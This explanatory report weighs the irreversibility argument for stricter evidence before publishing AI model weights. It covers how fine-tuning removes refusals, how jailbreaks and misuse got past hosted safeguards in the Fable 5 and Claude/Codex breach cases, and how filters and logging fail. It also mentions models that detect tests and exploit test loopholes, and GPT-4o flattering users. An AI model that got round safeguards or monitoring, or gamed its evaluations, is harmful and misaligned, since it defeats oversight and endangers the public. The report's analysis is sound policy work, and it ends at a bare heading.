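# Objections to the irreversibility argument for stricter evidence before open release of AI models

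## What is the irreversibility argument?

A finished AI model, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a very large file of numbers called weights. Training produces the weights, which determine how the model turns an input into an output. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but copying the file costs almost nothing, and anyone with a copy and enough computing hardware can run the model.

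Developers offer models to the public in two main ways. In hosted deployment, the developer or a partner keeps the weights private on its own servers, and users send requests through an app or their own software. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights so that anyone can download, run and modify the model. Many people call such models "open source", but Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that most of them come without the training code and data that the term usually implies. Some hosts offer an intermediate option, letting customers adapt a model without giving them the weights.

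The irreversibility argument is that open-weight release needs stronger evidence of safety than hosted deployment does, because a host can change or withdraw a model after release, but a developer cannot take back published weights. The argument concerns models that might have dangerous capabilities, such as helping a novice build a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks. For models too weak to be dangerous, Bengio and colleagues accept that the benefits of openness (cheaper research, private use, adaptation to neglected languages) may outweigh the added risk.

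### What a developer can still do after release

Most developers add safeguards against misuse to their models. Some are built into the weights by training the model to refuse harmful requests. Others operate outside the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), an account of how the company suspended and then restored one of its hosted models, describes classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block the ones that look dangerous. Anthropic also analyses past use for patterns of abuse, and a host can ban the accounts responsible. Users can get past safeguards with a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks.

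Someone who runs a downloaded model can leave out the classifiers. The trained refusals are part of the weights, but fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model, can remove them. People mostly use fine-tuning for ordinary purposes such as legal drafting or taking medical notes. Drawing on earlier experiments, Toh and Jain's *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) estimates that removing refusals takes a few hundred examples and a few hundred dollars of computing. Developers have tried to make refusals harder to remove. *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* (2025), guidance from the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, reports that dozens of training examples and a matter of minutes were enough to undo the fine-tuning methods then available.

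The powers that remain to the developer differ accordingly.

| Action | Hosted deployment | Open-weight release |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | The host changes the model or its filters for every user at once | The developer can publish a better version, and users can keep the old one |
| Monitor | The host can record and analyse requests | The developer cannot see what happens on other people's machines |
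| Ban users | The host closes the account | There is no account to close |
| Withdraw | The host switches the model off | The developer can stop further downloads, and existing copies keep working |

A few measures remain available after an open-weight model is released. The UK AI Security Institute notes that halting downloads still slows the model's spread, and that a safer replacement can make it obsolete sooner. Hosting platforms can also remove copies, which Bengio and colleagues regard as a real barrier to casual misusers but a weak one to determined misusers.

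In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside evaluators then found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI then restored the earlier version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model with over 3 million downloads a month, for which no such step was possible. Copies can spread within hours of a release. In April 2024 Microsoft researchers published WizardLM 2 and deleted it a few hours later because they had missed a required test for toxic output. By then, several people had downloaded the model and uploaded it elsewhere, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*.

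Fable 5 is the fullest example of hosted control. Anthropic released it on 9 June 2026. Three days later the US government placed export controls on it after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way past its safeguards. The order barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic could not check nationalities in real time, so it cut off everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. Willison (2026), a software developer whose script queried the model every minute, lost access at 9:59 that evening. Anthropic then trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless coding requests. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reported on 1 July that access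 was back worldwide. If the weights had been published, Anthropic could not have withdrawn the model within five hours or repaired it for every user.

### Missed dangers, false alarms and the burden of proof

Testing before release can miss a dangerous capability (a false negative) or lead people to treat a model as dangerous when it is not (a false positive, or false alarm). Anthropic considers the Fable 5 suspension something close to a false alarm because it found that several weaker models, including one with open weights, could identify the same software flaws as Fable 5 had in the Amazon report. The company had an obvious interest in that conclusion. If it is right, users went nineteen days without the model because of a mistake.

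Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed. Open-weight models are harder still to test, because the tester also has to judge versions that do not exist yet. Toh and Jain observe that a model can pass its evaluation and still lead to modified copies that would have failed, and that nobody checks these copies before they are used.

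Tests often fail to show whether a model is dangerous, and the decision to release it then depends on who carries the burden of proof. A standard of ruling in requires evidence that a danger is present before anyone restricts the model, while a standard of ruling out requires evidence that the danger is absent before release. As an example of ruling in, Toh and Jain cite the 2024 conclusion by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US agency, that the evidence did not yet justify restrictions on open weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on the governance of open-weight models, takes the opposite approach and would base decisions about openness on "demonstrated safety". When there is little evidence, ruling in misses more dangers and ruling out produces more false alarms.

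Developers already face this problem. In 2025 several companies could not rule out that their new models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons. They released the models anyway, with additional safeguards. This compromise is workable for a hosted model because the host can monitor the safeguards and strengthen them. An open-weight developer with the same doubts has much less room for compromise, because users can remove most of the safeguards it adds.

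### The argument, step by step

Set out in full, the argument has five premises and a conclusion.

1. Nobody can undo an open-weight release. Once people have copies, the developer cannot retrieve or repair them all.
2. A host can undo a hosted deployment, by changing the model, tightening its safeguards or withdrawing it.
3. Missing a real danger costs more than delaying the release of a model that was safe all along.
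4. Waiting yields evidence about whether a model is dangerous.
5. While a developer withholds the weights, the capability stays out of reach of people who would misuse it.

Therefore, open-weight release should have to meet a stricter standard of evidence than hosted deployment.

Permanence alone would not justify caution, since a published mathematical proof cannot be recalled either and few people object to that. The reason to worry comes from the premise about harm. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) state it most forcefully in *Superintelligence Strategy*, where they compare the weights of a model capable of helping to make weapons of mass destruction with a recipe for a bioweapon. They argue that once either is public, it is "irreversibly proliferated" and hostile groups can go on exploiting it indefinitely. A delay seems mild by comparison, as long as the developer can still publish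 later and the world has lost only time. The five premises by themselves imply only that the standard should be stricter. How much stricter depends on how much more harm a release could do than a delay, and on how likely the danger is.

The cases above give some support to the premise about evidence. Before Fable 5 came out, Anthropic, two governments' testers and several private organisations had spent thousands of hours in total attacking its safeguards, yet the Amazon bypass still surfaced within days of release. GPT-4o's faults also came to light only after the update was in use. Hosted deployment can therefore provide evidence for a later decision about the weights. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), a policy statement by a company that publishes open-weight models, proposes giving access first to a limited group, then to the general public with monitoring, and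 releasing the weights only if the results support it. Waiting can also reduce the risk of release. Defenders who get a model early can use it to find and repair weaknesses, so a model too risky to publish today may be safe to publish after those repairs.

The irreversibility argument assumes that withholding a model keeps a dangerous capability out of reach. If the capability is available anyway, delay deprives honest users of the model without hindering attackers. Thinking Machines used similar reasoning when it released its own model, Inkling. It fine-tuned versions of Inkling to comply with harmful requests, found that they offered no new help with weapons or cyberattacks compared with open-weight models already in circulation, and concluded that publishing the weights would add no material risk.

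The irreversibility argument is often made alongside a separate argument about misuse. Open-weight models are easier to misuse because users can remove the safeguards and nobody monitors how the models are used. That would be a reason for extra testing even if developers could recall every copy after a month. Conversely, even if safeguards were impossible to remove, developers could not recall a model that turned out to have a danger everyone had overlooked. Casper and colleagues list arbitrary modification, use without oversight and irreversible spread as separate difficulties. The distinction matters because better protection against fine-tuning would address much of the worry about misuse but would not make a release reversible.

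### Who advances it

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute gave one of the plainest recent statements of the premise that open release is irreversible. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* lists what hosts can do (detect misuse, improve safeguards, control access, withdraw a model) and says that after an open-weight release "these options are lost permanently". For models with dangerous capabilities, it says, release "creates a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse." The institute does not demand a particular standard of proof there, and it speaks of balancing security against benefits it calls real. Its 2025 guidance comes closer to calling for stricter evidence, as it treats tests of what a model can do after hostile fine-tuning as a crucial step before open release.

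Bengio and colleagues write that "Once released, model weights cannot be recalled". For this reason, and because bad actors can fine-tune away a model's protections, they argue that developers of open-weight models should carry out the evaluations usual for closed models, plus additional ones. They also acknowledge an "evidence dilemma": acting too early can lock in measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) argues that every action before release matters more because open releases are irreversible.

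Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) give the most complete version of the argument in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, written for Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and Z.ai, a Chinese company that publishes its leading models. They call open-weight releases "one-directional" because a developer can publish a closed model's weights later but cannot withdraw them afterwards. They conclude that open-weight models should trigger concern before release at lower capability levels than hosted models. Z.ai released its model GLM-5.3 in stages in 2026. Vetted security partners tested the model first, then the company broadened hosted access, and it published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Because Z.ai's business depends on open release, it gains little by exaggerating the case against open release, so its agreement counts for more than that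 of a company selling hosted access.

Hendrycks and colleagues go beyond demanding evidence and propose an international ban on publishing the weights of any model with the skills of an expert virologist. In practice, developers generally fall well short of even the moderate position. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026 against four criteria for evaluation suited to open weights. One family met all four, and most met none.

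### Where the objections apply

The opposition is organised and well funded. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July, has 235 corporate signatories, including NVIDIA, Amazon and OpenAI, which signed somewhat later. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) interprets the letter as an attempt to prevent American limits on open weights, and quotes its warning that closed models "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect".

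Critics raise four objections to the argument, all of which are consistent with published weights staying public. The first is that developers overstate how well a host can undo a deployment, because hosted models can be jailbroken and their private weights can be stolen (copied without authorisation). The second is that openness has permanent benefits too, and a fair comparison would have to count these along with the lasting harms before concluding that a missed danger does more harm than a delay. The third is that withholding a model does not keep its capability out of reach for long, because rivals soon match it. The fourth is that the world cannot always make up for a delay later, because long withholding can let an early advantage grow into entrenched power that is hard to reverse.

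## How does irreversibility raise the evidence required?

Since the 1970s, economists have studied when to take an irreversible step and when to wait until its consequences are clearer. They found that the step has to meet a higher standard when waiting is possible and would reveal more about the consequences. The same reasoning gives a rough way to estimate how much higher the standard should be for publishing a model's weights.

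### Option value

The earliest work concerned land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to preserve or develop a natural area. An owner who preserves a forest can still clear it later, but clearing it is permanent. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. Both papers found that ordinary cost-benefit analysis chooses the irreversible step too often when it replaces every uncertain future value with its average and picks the option with the better total. Henry showed that this happens even when the decision-maker is not averse to risk.

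The mistake is to leave out option value, the worth of keeping a choice open until more is known. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives a formula for it. If a and b are the eventual payoffs of two courses of action, both uncertain today, then

option value = E[max(a, b)] − max(E[a], E[b])

where E means the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. The first term is the average payoff to someone who learns the outcome and then takes the better course. The second is the payoff to someone who has to commit today to the course with the better average. The first can never be smaller than the second. Fisher also proved that this is the same quantity that Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, in their 1994 book *Investment Under Uncertainty*, assigned to a firm's freedom to postpone an investment.

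*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) gives the example of a firm that can spend $800 on a factory that makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today, and next year the price will move permanently to either $150 or $50, with equal chances. At 10% interest, the expected revenue is worth $1,100 today, so building now yields an expected profit of $300, and the textbook rule is to build. But if the firm waits a year and builds only if the price rises, its expected profit is worth $386 today, because it avoids spending $800 on a factory that would be worth $550 if the price fell. The firm should therefore build immediately only if the factory costs less than $642, compared with $1,100 if it had to build today or never.

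Irreversibility raises the evidence required only if the decision-maker can wait and would learn something by waiting. Pindyck notes that irreversibility matters less when there is little time to wait or waiting is expensive, for instance when a competitor is about to enter a market with room for only one firm. If a year's wait revealed nothing about the price, it would only postpone the revenue. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a guide to using the idea in public decisions, says that delay gains nothing when nobody can resolve the ignorance. Arrow and Fisher did not think irreversible acts were wrong in themselves. In their account, irreversibility reduces the benefits of acting, and the decision-maker then weighs the reduced benefits against the costs as usual.

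Their result holds for all-or-nothing choices, such as publishing weights, but is less reliable for choices of degree. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the result holds more widely than economists had recognised but fails when people are very reluctant to trade benefits at one time for benefits at another.

How the information arrives also matters. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, give the example of an oil company that can learn whether there is oil off the California coast only by drilling exploratory wells. When only development brings information, the case for doing some of it gets stronger. But biologists can study the medicinal properties of forest plants without anyone clearing the forest, and Fisher and Hanemann thought most environmental decisions were like this.

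Hosting a model falls somewhere between drilling and studying plants, since the developer learns from real use but keeps the weights. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a paper about companies adopting AI, takes a similar view of pilot projects, which use resources but teach a company things it would not learn by waiting, and leave the full commitment for later. The paper also repeats a caution from earlier research that a staged decision is a real option only if the decision-maker has a credible right to go ahead later, a limit on the possible loss, and a genuine decision to make at the end. If a developer has already promised to publish a model whatever happens, hosting it for six months first delays the release without creating a real option.

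Recent work on regulating AI supports a similar conclusion. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, find that when society can learn about a technology's risks over time, adoption should start slowly and then speed up. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, study a firm that can scale a technology up but never back down, and that may care too little about harm to others. They prove that a cap on scale that adjusts as evidence comes in gives the regulator the best worst-case result. In both papers, scale can rise gradually, but publishing a model's weights allows unlimited copies at once, so any gradual learning has to happen before release.

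### An illustrative calculation

The calculation below applies option value to the release decision, using invented numbers rather than estimates of any real model's risk. A developer has a model that has passed its tests. The developer can publish the weights now, or host the model for w months and then publish them if no danger has appeared.

| Symbol | Meaning | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that the model has a missed danger | Unknown |
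| x | Monthly gain of open over hosted, if the model is safe | 1 |
| w | Months of hosting before publication | 6 |
| h | Monthly net harm of a dangerous open model | 100 |
| T | Months that harm would run | 60 |
| d | Months until someone notices the danger (no more than w) | 3 |
| s | Share of later harm that withdrawal stops | 1 |

One unit is the extra good a safe model does each month because it is open. Net harm is the harm a dangerous model does minus the good it does, counting only harm that would not have happened without the release (the release's marginal risk).

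Suppose first that the model is safe, which has probability 1−p. Publishing now brings the gains of openness w months sooner, and after that the two plans are identical, so the advantage of publishing now is xw, or 6 units.

If the model is dangerous, publishing now leads to harm of hT, or 6,000 units. Under the hosting plan, suppose that the model does as much harm as an open one until someone notices. That is generous to the case for publishing, since a host's filters and monitoring would probably prevent some of it. The harm up to that point is hd, or 300 units. The developer then withdraws the model and never publishes it. Withdrawal stops a share s of the remaining harm, so (1−s)·h·(T−d) still occurs. The harm that hosting first avoids is therefore

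hT − hd − (1−s)·h·(T−d) = s·h·(T−d)

which is 5,700 units at the baseline. Weighting each case by its probability, publishing now is better only if

(1−p)·xw > p·s·h·(T−d)

and dividing both sides by (1−p) and by s·h·(T−d) gives

**p/(1−p) < xw / [s·h·(T−d)]**

The left side is the odds of a missed danger, and with the baseline values the right side is 6/5,700, or 1/950. The developer should publish now only if it has good reason to put those odds below about 1 in 950, a probability of roughly 0.1%, and should otherwise host the model first.

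In this calculation, the whole case for waiting depends on irreversibility. If a developer could recall published weights as completely as it can switch off a hosted model, a dangerous model would do three months of harm under either plan. Hosting first would prevent no additional harm, so publishing now would be better however likely the model was to be dangerous.

The bar also depends on whether the developer can publish later. If the developer had to decide today, once and for all, whether the model would be open or hosted for the next 60 months, caution would mean giving up 60 units instead of 6, and the bar would be 1 in 95. The option to publish later makes the bar ten times stricter because caution then means giving up only a tenth as much. At odds of 1 in 500, for example, publishing today is worth about 48.5 units more than hosting for good, so a developer with only those two choices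 should publish. As in the widget factory example, waiting is better than either choice, since hosting for six months and then publishing if all is well is worth about 53.9 units more than hosting for good.

Odds of 1 in 950 are hard to demonstrate, and a track record alone will not be enough. By a standard rule of statistics, after n comparable cases without a failure, a failure rate of up to about 3/n is still consistent with the record at 95% confidence. A developer would therefore need about 2,850 comparable releases without a missed danger. Even if all 37 families of open-weight models that Paskov and colleagues reviewed proved safe, a failure rate of 8% would remain plausible. The evidence would have to come from close testing of the particular model, or from a convincing argument that it lacks the skills to do serious harm.

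Developers' waiting periods vary widely. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) compares five releases. OpenAI published the largest version of GPT-2 264 days after announcing it. Moonshot began hosting Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights eleven days later. The developers of Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss published the weights on the day they announced the models. If a danger takes three months to notice, eleven days of hosting will usually be too short to reveal it. The developer has then delayed the release and still publishes a dangerous model, which is why the formula requires d to be no more than w.

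### What the objections would change

Each objection to the irreversibility argument is a claim about part of the formula. Jailbreaks and weight theft lower s, because withdrawing a model stops less of the later harm if the host keeps it running behind safeguards that people can get past, or if a thief already has a copy. Rivals shorten T, because most of the harm would happen anyway once someone else has published an equivalent model. The lasting benefits of openness add a term to xw in the numerator, for any benefits permanently lost by waiting. Entrenchment adds another, for the harm from any advantage that becomes hard to reverse while the weights stay private.

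All of these changes raise the odds of danger that a developer could accept, but from a low baseline of 1 in 950. Halving s only doubles those odds, to 1 in 475. To raise them to 1 in 95, a critic would have to show that s or T−d is a tenth of its baseline value, or that the loss from waiting is ten times the six months of lost openness. Several smaller changes could together have the same effect, because cuts in s and T−d multiply.

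### Where the calculation is weak

Nobody knows the true values of p and h. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to estimate harm of this kind. It splits the risk from AI-assisted cyberattacks into nine scenarios and estimates, for each, how many attackers there are, how often they try, how often they succeed and how much damage results. Nine security experts supplied the estimates for one scenario, and language models simulating experts supplied them for the other eight. Attackers publish little about their operations, so even the figures for attacks without AI are uncertain. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers, and they did not model in detail how defenders would respond.

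A more elaborate formula has the same problem. Commey modeled the release decision with four policies, ranging from permanent controlled access to immediate publication with minimal restrictions. He ran the model on 2,048 combinations of assumptions, then repeated this with narrower and wider ranges. Controlled access was the best policy in 7.7% of cases with the narrow ranges and 32.3% with the wide ones, so the result depended heavily on what the analyst had considered possible beforehand. Commey also lists six unmeasured quantities that a real decision would require, including how much harm comes from attackers who could act only if public access were easy.

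The OECD describes a study of Costa Rica in which option value justified preserving more forest, but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions about what the forest was worth. Similarly, for AI models, a disagreement over h can easily matter more than everything else. If h is 10 instead of 100, the bar is 1 in 95, and if it is 1,000, the bar is 1 in 9,500. The formula is more useful for finding out which number two people disagree about than for deciding what to do.

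Using a single average for h also hides the possibility that rare disasters account for most of the harm. Murray and colleagues think damage per attack probably follows this heavy-tailed pattern. Suppose that 99 of 100 dangerous releases each do 1 unit of harm a month and the other does 9,901. The average is 100, but someone who had seen only the ordinary cases would put h at 1 and accept odds of about 1 in 10, which is a hundred times too lax.

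Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, shows an extreme form of this problem. Events far outside the normal range are so rare that experience gives little evidence of their probability. If that probability falls slowly enough as the events get worse, the calculated value of guarding against them has no upper limit for someone averse to risk. Weitzman could get a finite answer only by assuming a value for avoiding the end of civilisation, and the answer depended heavily on that assumption. In the release formula, an unlimited h would rule out every open release, however remote the danger. The same reasoning could rule out withholding, which may carry remote risks of disaster too. Anyone who relies on extreme outcomes to justify a strict bar needs to say how bad they could be and how a particular model could cause them.

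The calculation leaves out two further effects, one that counts against waiting and one that favors it. First, a safe model may look dangerous while the developer is hosting it. If a false alarm kept it closed for the remaining 54 months, the loss would be nine times that of the planned delay, so a false alarm for one safe model in nine would double the expected loss from waiting. Second, waiting gives defenders time to make repairs. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that their speed limit can account for this benefit.

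The most doubtful assumption is that hosted use reveals the dangers that matter. Tse and colleagues judge a hosted model by how it behaves as deployed, but an open-weight model by the worst that skilled users could get out of it, because users can fine-tune published weights. Six months of hosting without incident is good evidence about the hosted version, but much weaker evidence about the modified copies users would make after publication.

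If hosting exposes only one in five of the dangers that matter, it avoids only a fifth as much harm on average, and the threshold loosens from 1 in 950 to 1 in 190. If it exposes none, waiting achieves nothing but delay for a developer that will publish regardless. Publication could still be dangerous, so the developer would have to look for the danger in some other way, most obviously by fine-tuning the model for harmful purposes itself, as Thinking Machines did with Inkling. This is like studying the forest's plants before deciding whether to clear it. The developer can run such tests before anyone outside has the weights, and may learn more from a few weeks of good testing than from months of ordinary hosted use.

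## Do jailbreaks make hosted models irreversible too?

The irreversibility argument relies on a host's ability to correct its mistakes. Critics reply that people regularly get past the safeguards on hosted models and can do permanent harm when they do. If a criminal uses a hosted model to break into a company and steal data, the criminal still has the data after the host switches the model off. If a hosted model helps someone design a weapon, withdrawing the model does not erase the design. A developer that serves hundreds of millions of people a model whose safeguards often fail might then have little more control than one that publishes its weights, and a stricter standard for publication alone would be hard to justify.

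This objection combines three claims: users can bypass safeguards, hosts notice misuse late, and hosts cannot withdraw a model once it is in use. Good evidence supports the first two. But only the third would make hosted deployment as irreversible as publication, and jailbreaks do not show that it is true. Someone with a jailbreak can get an answer that the host meant to block, but still has to send the request to the host's servers.

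### How well safeguards hold

The most detailed recent figures concern Fable 5, the Anthropic model that the US government restricted in June 2026. Anthropic distinguishes narrow jailbreaks, which unlock one specific behaviour, from universal jailbreaks, which unlock a whole class of behaviours. At launch, Anthropic reported that outsiders had spent over 1,000 hours in a bug bounty, which rewards people for finding flaws, without producing a universal jailbreak. An outside partner also sent the model single requests for help with cyberattacks, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreaks, and Fable 5 complied with none of the requests.

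In a brief initial test of the safeguards, the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation examined the safeguards before and after Anthropic repaired them in June, and Anthropic says the center's researchers agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. By 30 June nobody had found a universal jailbreak, although Anthropic thinks someone probably will.

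Anthropic released all of these results, and it benefits from a reputation for strong safeguards. The results also measure hours of testing, not how long safeguards last once the public has the model. By the 3/n rule used earlier for release records, 1,000 hours without a success is still consistent with a rate as high as one success every 333 hours. A hundred attackers as skilled as the testers could put in 333 hours of combined work in less than four hours. The tests are better evidence that a universal jailbreak is hard to find than that it is out of reach. This fits Anthropic's aim, which is to make jailbreaks take enough time and effort that it can detect them before people use them at scale.

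Anthropic considers the Amazon researchers' bypass minor. It is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies on a draft scale for judging such findings. The scale scores a jailbreak on how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort an attack would still need, and how easily other people could find the technique.

*Fable 5-safe-v2-final-final*, from the newsletter mtslive, argues that getting one forbidden answer out of Fable 5 is much easier than avoiding detection through a long attack. It cites a UK AI Security Institute test in which a model has to take over a simulated corporate network in 32 steps. A filter that catches one harmful step in ten lets a single step through 90% of the time, but if it judges each step independently, it lets all 32 through only about 3% of the time. The steps are unlikely to be independent,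 though, since a jailbreak that works once may well work again. An attacker who can retry after each blocked request also has much better odds.

### Misuse that hosts noticed late

One low-skilled attacker kept up that kind of long campaign on hosted models. OALABS Research's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* analyses more than 1,000 sessions in which he used Claude Code and Codex, Anthropic's and OpenAI's programming agents. He broke into at least 14 companies. In those sessions, Claude flagged nine policy violations and Codex flagged one.

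Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) reports that most of the flags came when the attacker asked how to make money from the stolen data, so the break-ins set off very few. He got around most of the flags, or all of them according to Uren's *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026). The logs contain no proof that he made any money.

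The case came to light by luck. The attacker had installed his agents on someone else's server, and the server's owner discovered the intrusion, copied the attacker's files and gave them to OALABS Research in June. The logs show that the attacker had taken over a software developer's Claude installation by mid-February 2026, so the misuse may have gone on for about four months.

The attacker used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, which were at least a generation old by then. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it noted that even the later Opus 4.6 had no safeguards that block cyberattack requests. The case is therefore strong evidence that hosts have offered the public capable models with safeguards that barely slowed a novice down, though it is weak evidence about how Fable 5's classifiers would have performed.

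Better filters may not fully solve the problem. Uren thinks the case shows less about weak safeguards than about how hard it is to tell criminal hacking from legitimate security work, since the two can involve identical requests and differ only in the user's intent. The investigators, whose work was legitimate, ran into several policy violations when they used Claude to build a tool for analysing the attacker's logs.

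Cisco Talos, a security research group, found a similar pattern in a wider collection of logs that attackers had left exposed. Most of the attackers got models to comply without any sophisticated technique, across different models and platforms. In one case, a model supplied a basic tool for flooding websites with traffic before it resisted helping further. Both sets of logs come from people careless enough to leave them behind, and attackers whom a host stopped on the first day would leave little to find. Neither collection can therefore show how often safeguards fail overall.

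Hosts catch some attackers themselves. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that it attributes with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group had used Claude Code against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and had broken into a few of them. Detection worked better than in the OALABS case, but it came too late for the organisations that had already been breached.

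### Patching, banning and tracing

Resilient Cyber (2026), a security newsletter, points out that Anthropic banned the accounts and notified the victims after discovering the espionage campaign. Anthropic could have done neither if the group had run an open-weight model on its own hardware.

Each of these powers has limits. A patch can burden honest users. When the new classifier on Fable 5 flags a request, the host sends it to Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, and Resilient Cyber reports that this has frustrated security researchers whose legitimate work is rerouted. Bans work poorly against stolen accounts. The OALABS attacker had several other stolen Claude installations in his files, so closing one account would have inconvenienced its real owner and left the attacker with the others.

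Tracing depends on how long the host keeps its records. Anthropic requires all traffic on Fable 5 and comparable models to be kept for 30 days, partly to spot attacks spread over many requests, and deletes it afterwards in almost all cases. An investigator with only those records would see just the final month of a four-month campaign.

The security writer Joshua Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that logging also deters attackers. Until mid-2026, in his account, attackers who wanted the most capable AI agents had to use hosted models. They knew the host was recording what they did, and that if they were later discovered, defenders could use the records to learn their methods, goals and targets. Saxe thinks this risk helped limit attackers' use of AI agents. He expects that limit to disappear now that they can run GLM-5.2, a capable open-weight model, in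 private.

Saxe doesn't say how many attackers logging deterred, and some evidence contradicts him. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), which covers the Talos research, reports that hackers of all skill levels were mostly using closed models. The OALABS attacker worried so little about exposure that he had Claude edit a CV with his full name on it. The state-sponsored group also used Claude, though it had far more to lose.

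But the Talos evidence cannot settle the question. The group collected its logs from computers running tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Gemini, so it was bound to find mostly hosted models. The sample would miss anyone who avoided those tools because of the logging. Talos also saw one attacker abandon a restricted model for an uncensored one, which completed the task. Logging probably deters some attackers, but the size of the effect is unknown. Saxe himself wants defenders to have wide access to developers' best models, even if attackers sometimes get in too, and does not conclude that developers should restrict them.

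### The June 2026 withdrawal

Whether or not a host can stop individual attackers, it can withdraw the model as a last resort, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. Anthropic had released both on 9 June, but it gave Mythos 5 only to a small group of organisations that defend important software. The two share the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) says a US official confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the 12 June order. The order's ban on foreign nationals applied even to those who worked for Anthropic. On 26 June the government approved renewed access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and the public regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

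Parts of this account are disputed. Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) dates Amazon's warning to the White House to 12 June, the same day as the order, while Anthropic does not date it. In its statement that evening, Anthropic complained that the government's letter did not detail the concern and that the company had received only verbal evidence. It described the flaws the model had found as few, minor and already known.

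Anthropic's account of 30 June adds that in one case the model had written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic says every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. Press reports summarised by Resilient Cyber were more alarming, suggesting that the jailbreak could turn the models into unrestricted hacking tools. The US testers' favourable view of the safeguards fits Anthropic's version better, but Anthropic is also the source for that view.

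Whichever side is right about severity, Anthropic still controlled the model and was able to withdraw it within hours, even though it had deployed it to hundreds of millions of people.

The episode is much weaker evidence that hosts will choose to use this power. Anthropic acted under a legal order that it openly disagreed with, arguing that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a commercial model and that the same standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases by the leading developers. Without the order, it would presumably have kept serving Fable 5 while it worked on a patch. The withdrawal also didn't interrupt any known attack, so it showed how fast a host can act but not how much harm that prevents.

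The harm to users helps explain the reluctance to withdraw a model. Every Fable 5 customer lost access to it, and defenders lost access to Mythos 5, which they were using to find and repair flaws in important software. The more people rely on a model, the more harm a withdrawal does and the harder it is for the host to justify on uncertain evidence.

### The November 2026 release pause

A host can avoid those costs by holding a model back before anyone depends on it. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported on 30 November 2026 that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. The pause is to last until the company's misuse filters improve. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced it in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he wrote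 that the potential for misuse depends on which safeguards developers use and how they test them.

Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic also postponed training its next model by at least six weeks. The delay is meant to protect the weights and improve the model's alignment, meaning how well it follows human intentions and values. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safeguards, monitoring and similar work, and was moving more than 100 others.

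The release pause supports the critics on one point, because Anthropic has some of the best published results for its safeguards and still did not think its filters were ready for its next models. But Anthropic also controlled the decision, and could wait for better filters without taking anything away from existing users. The pause is voluntary and covers only new models, so it does not show what Anthropic would do if it found that a model in wide use was impossible to secure.

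### What jailbreaks do to the release calculation

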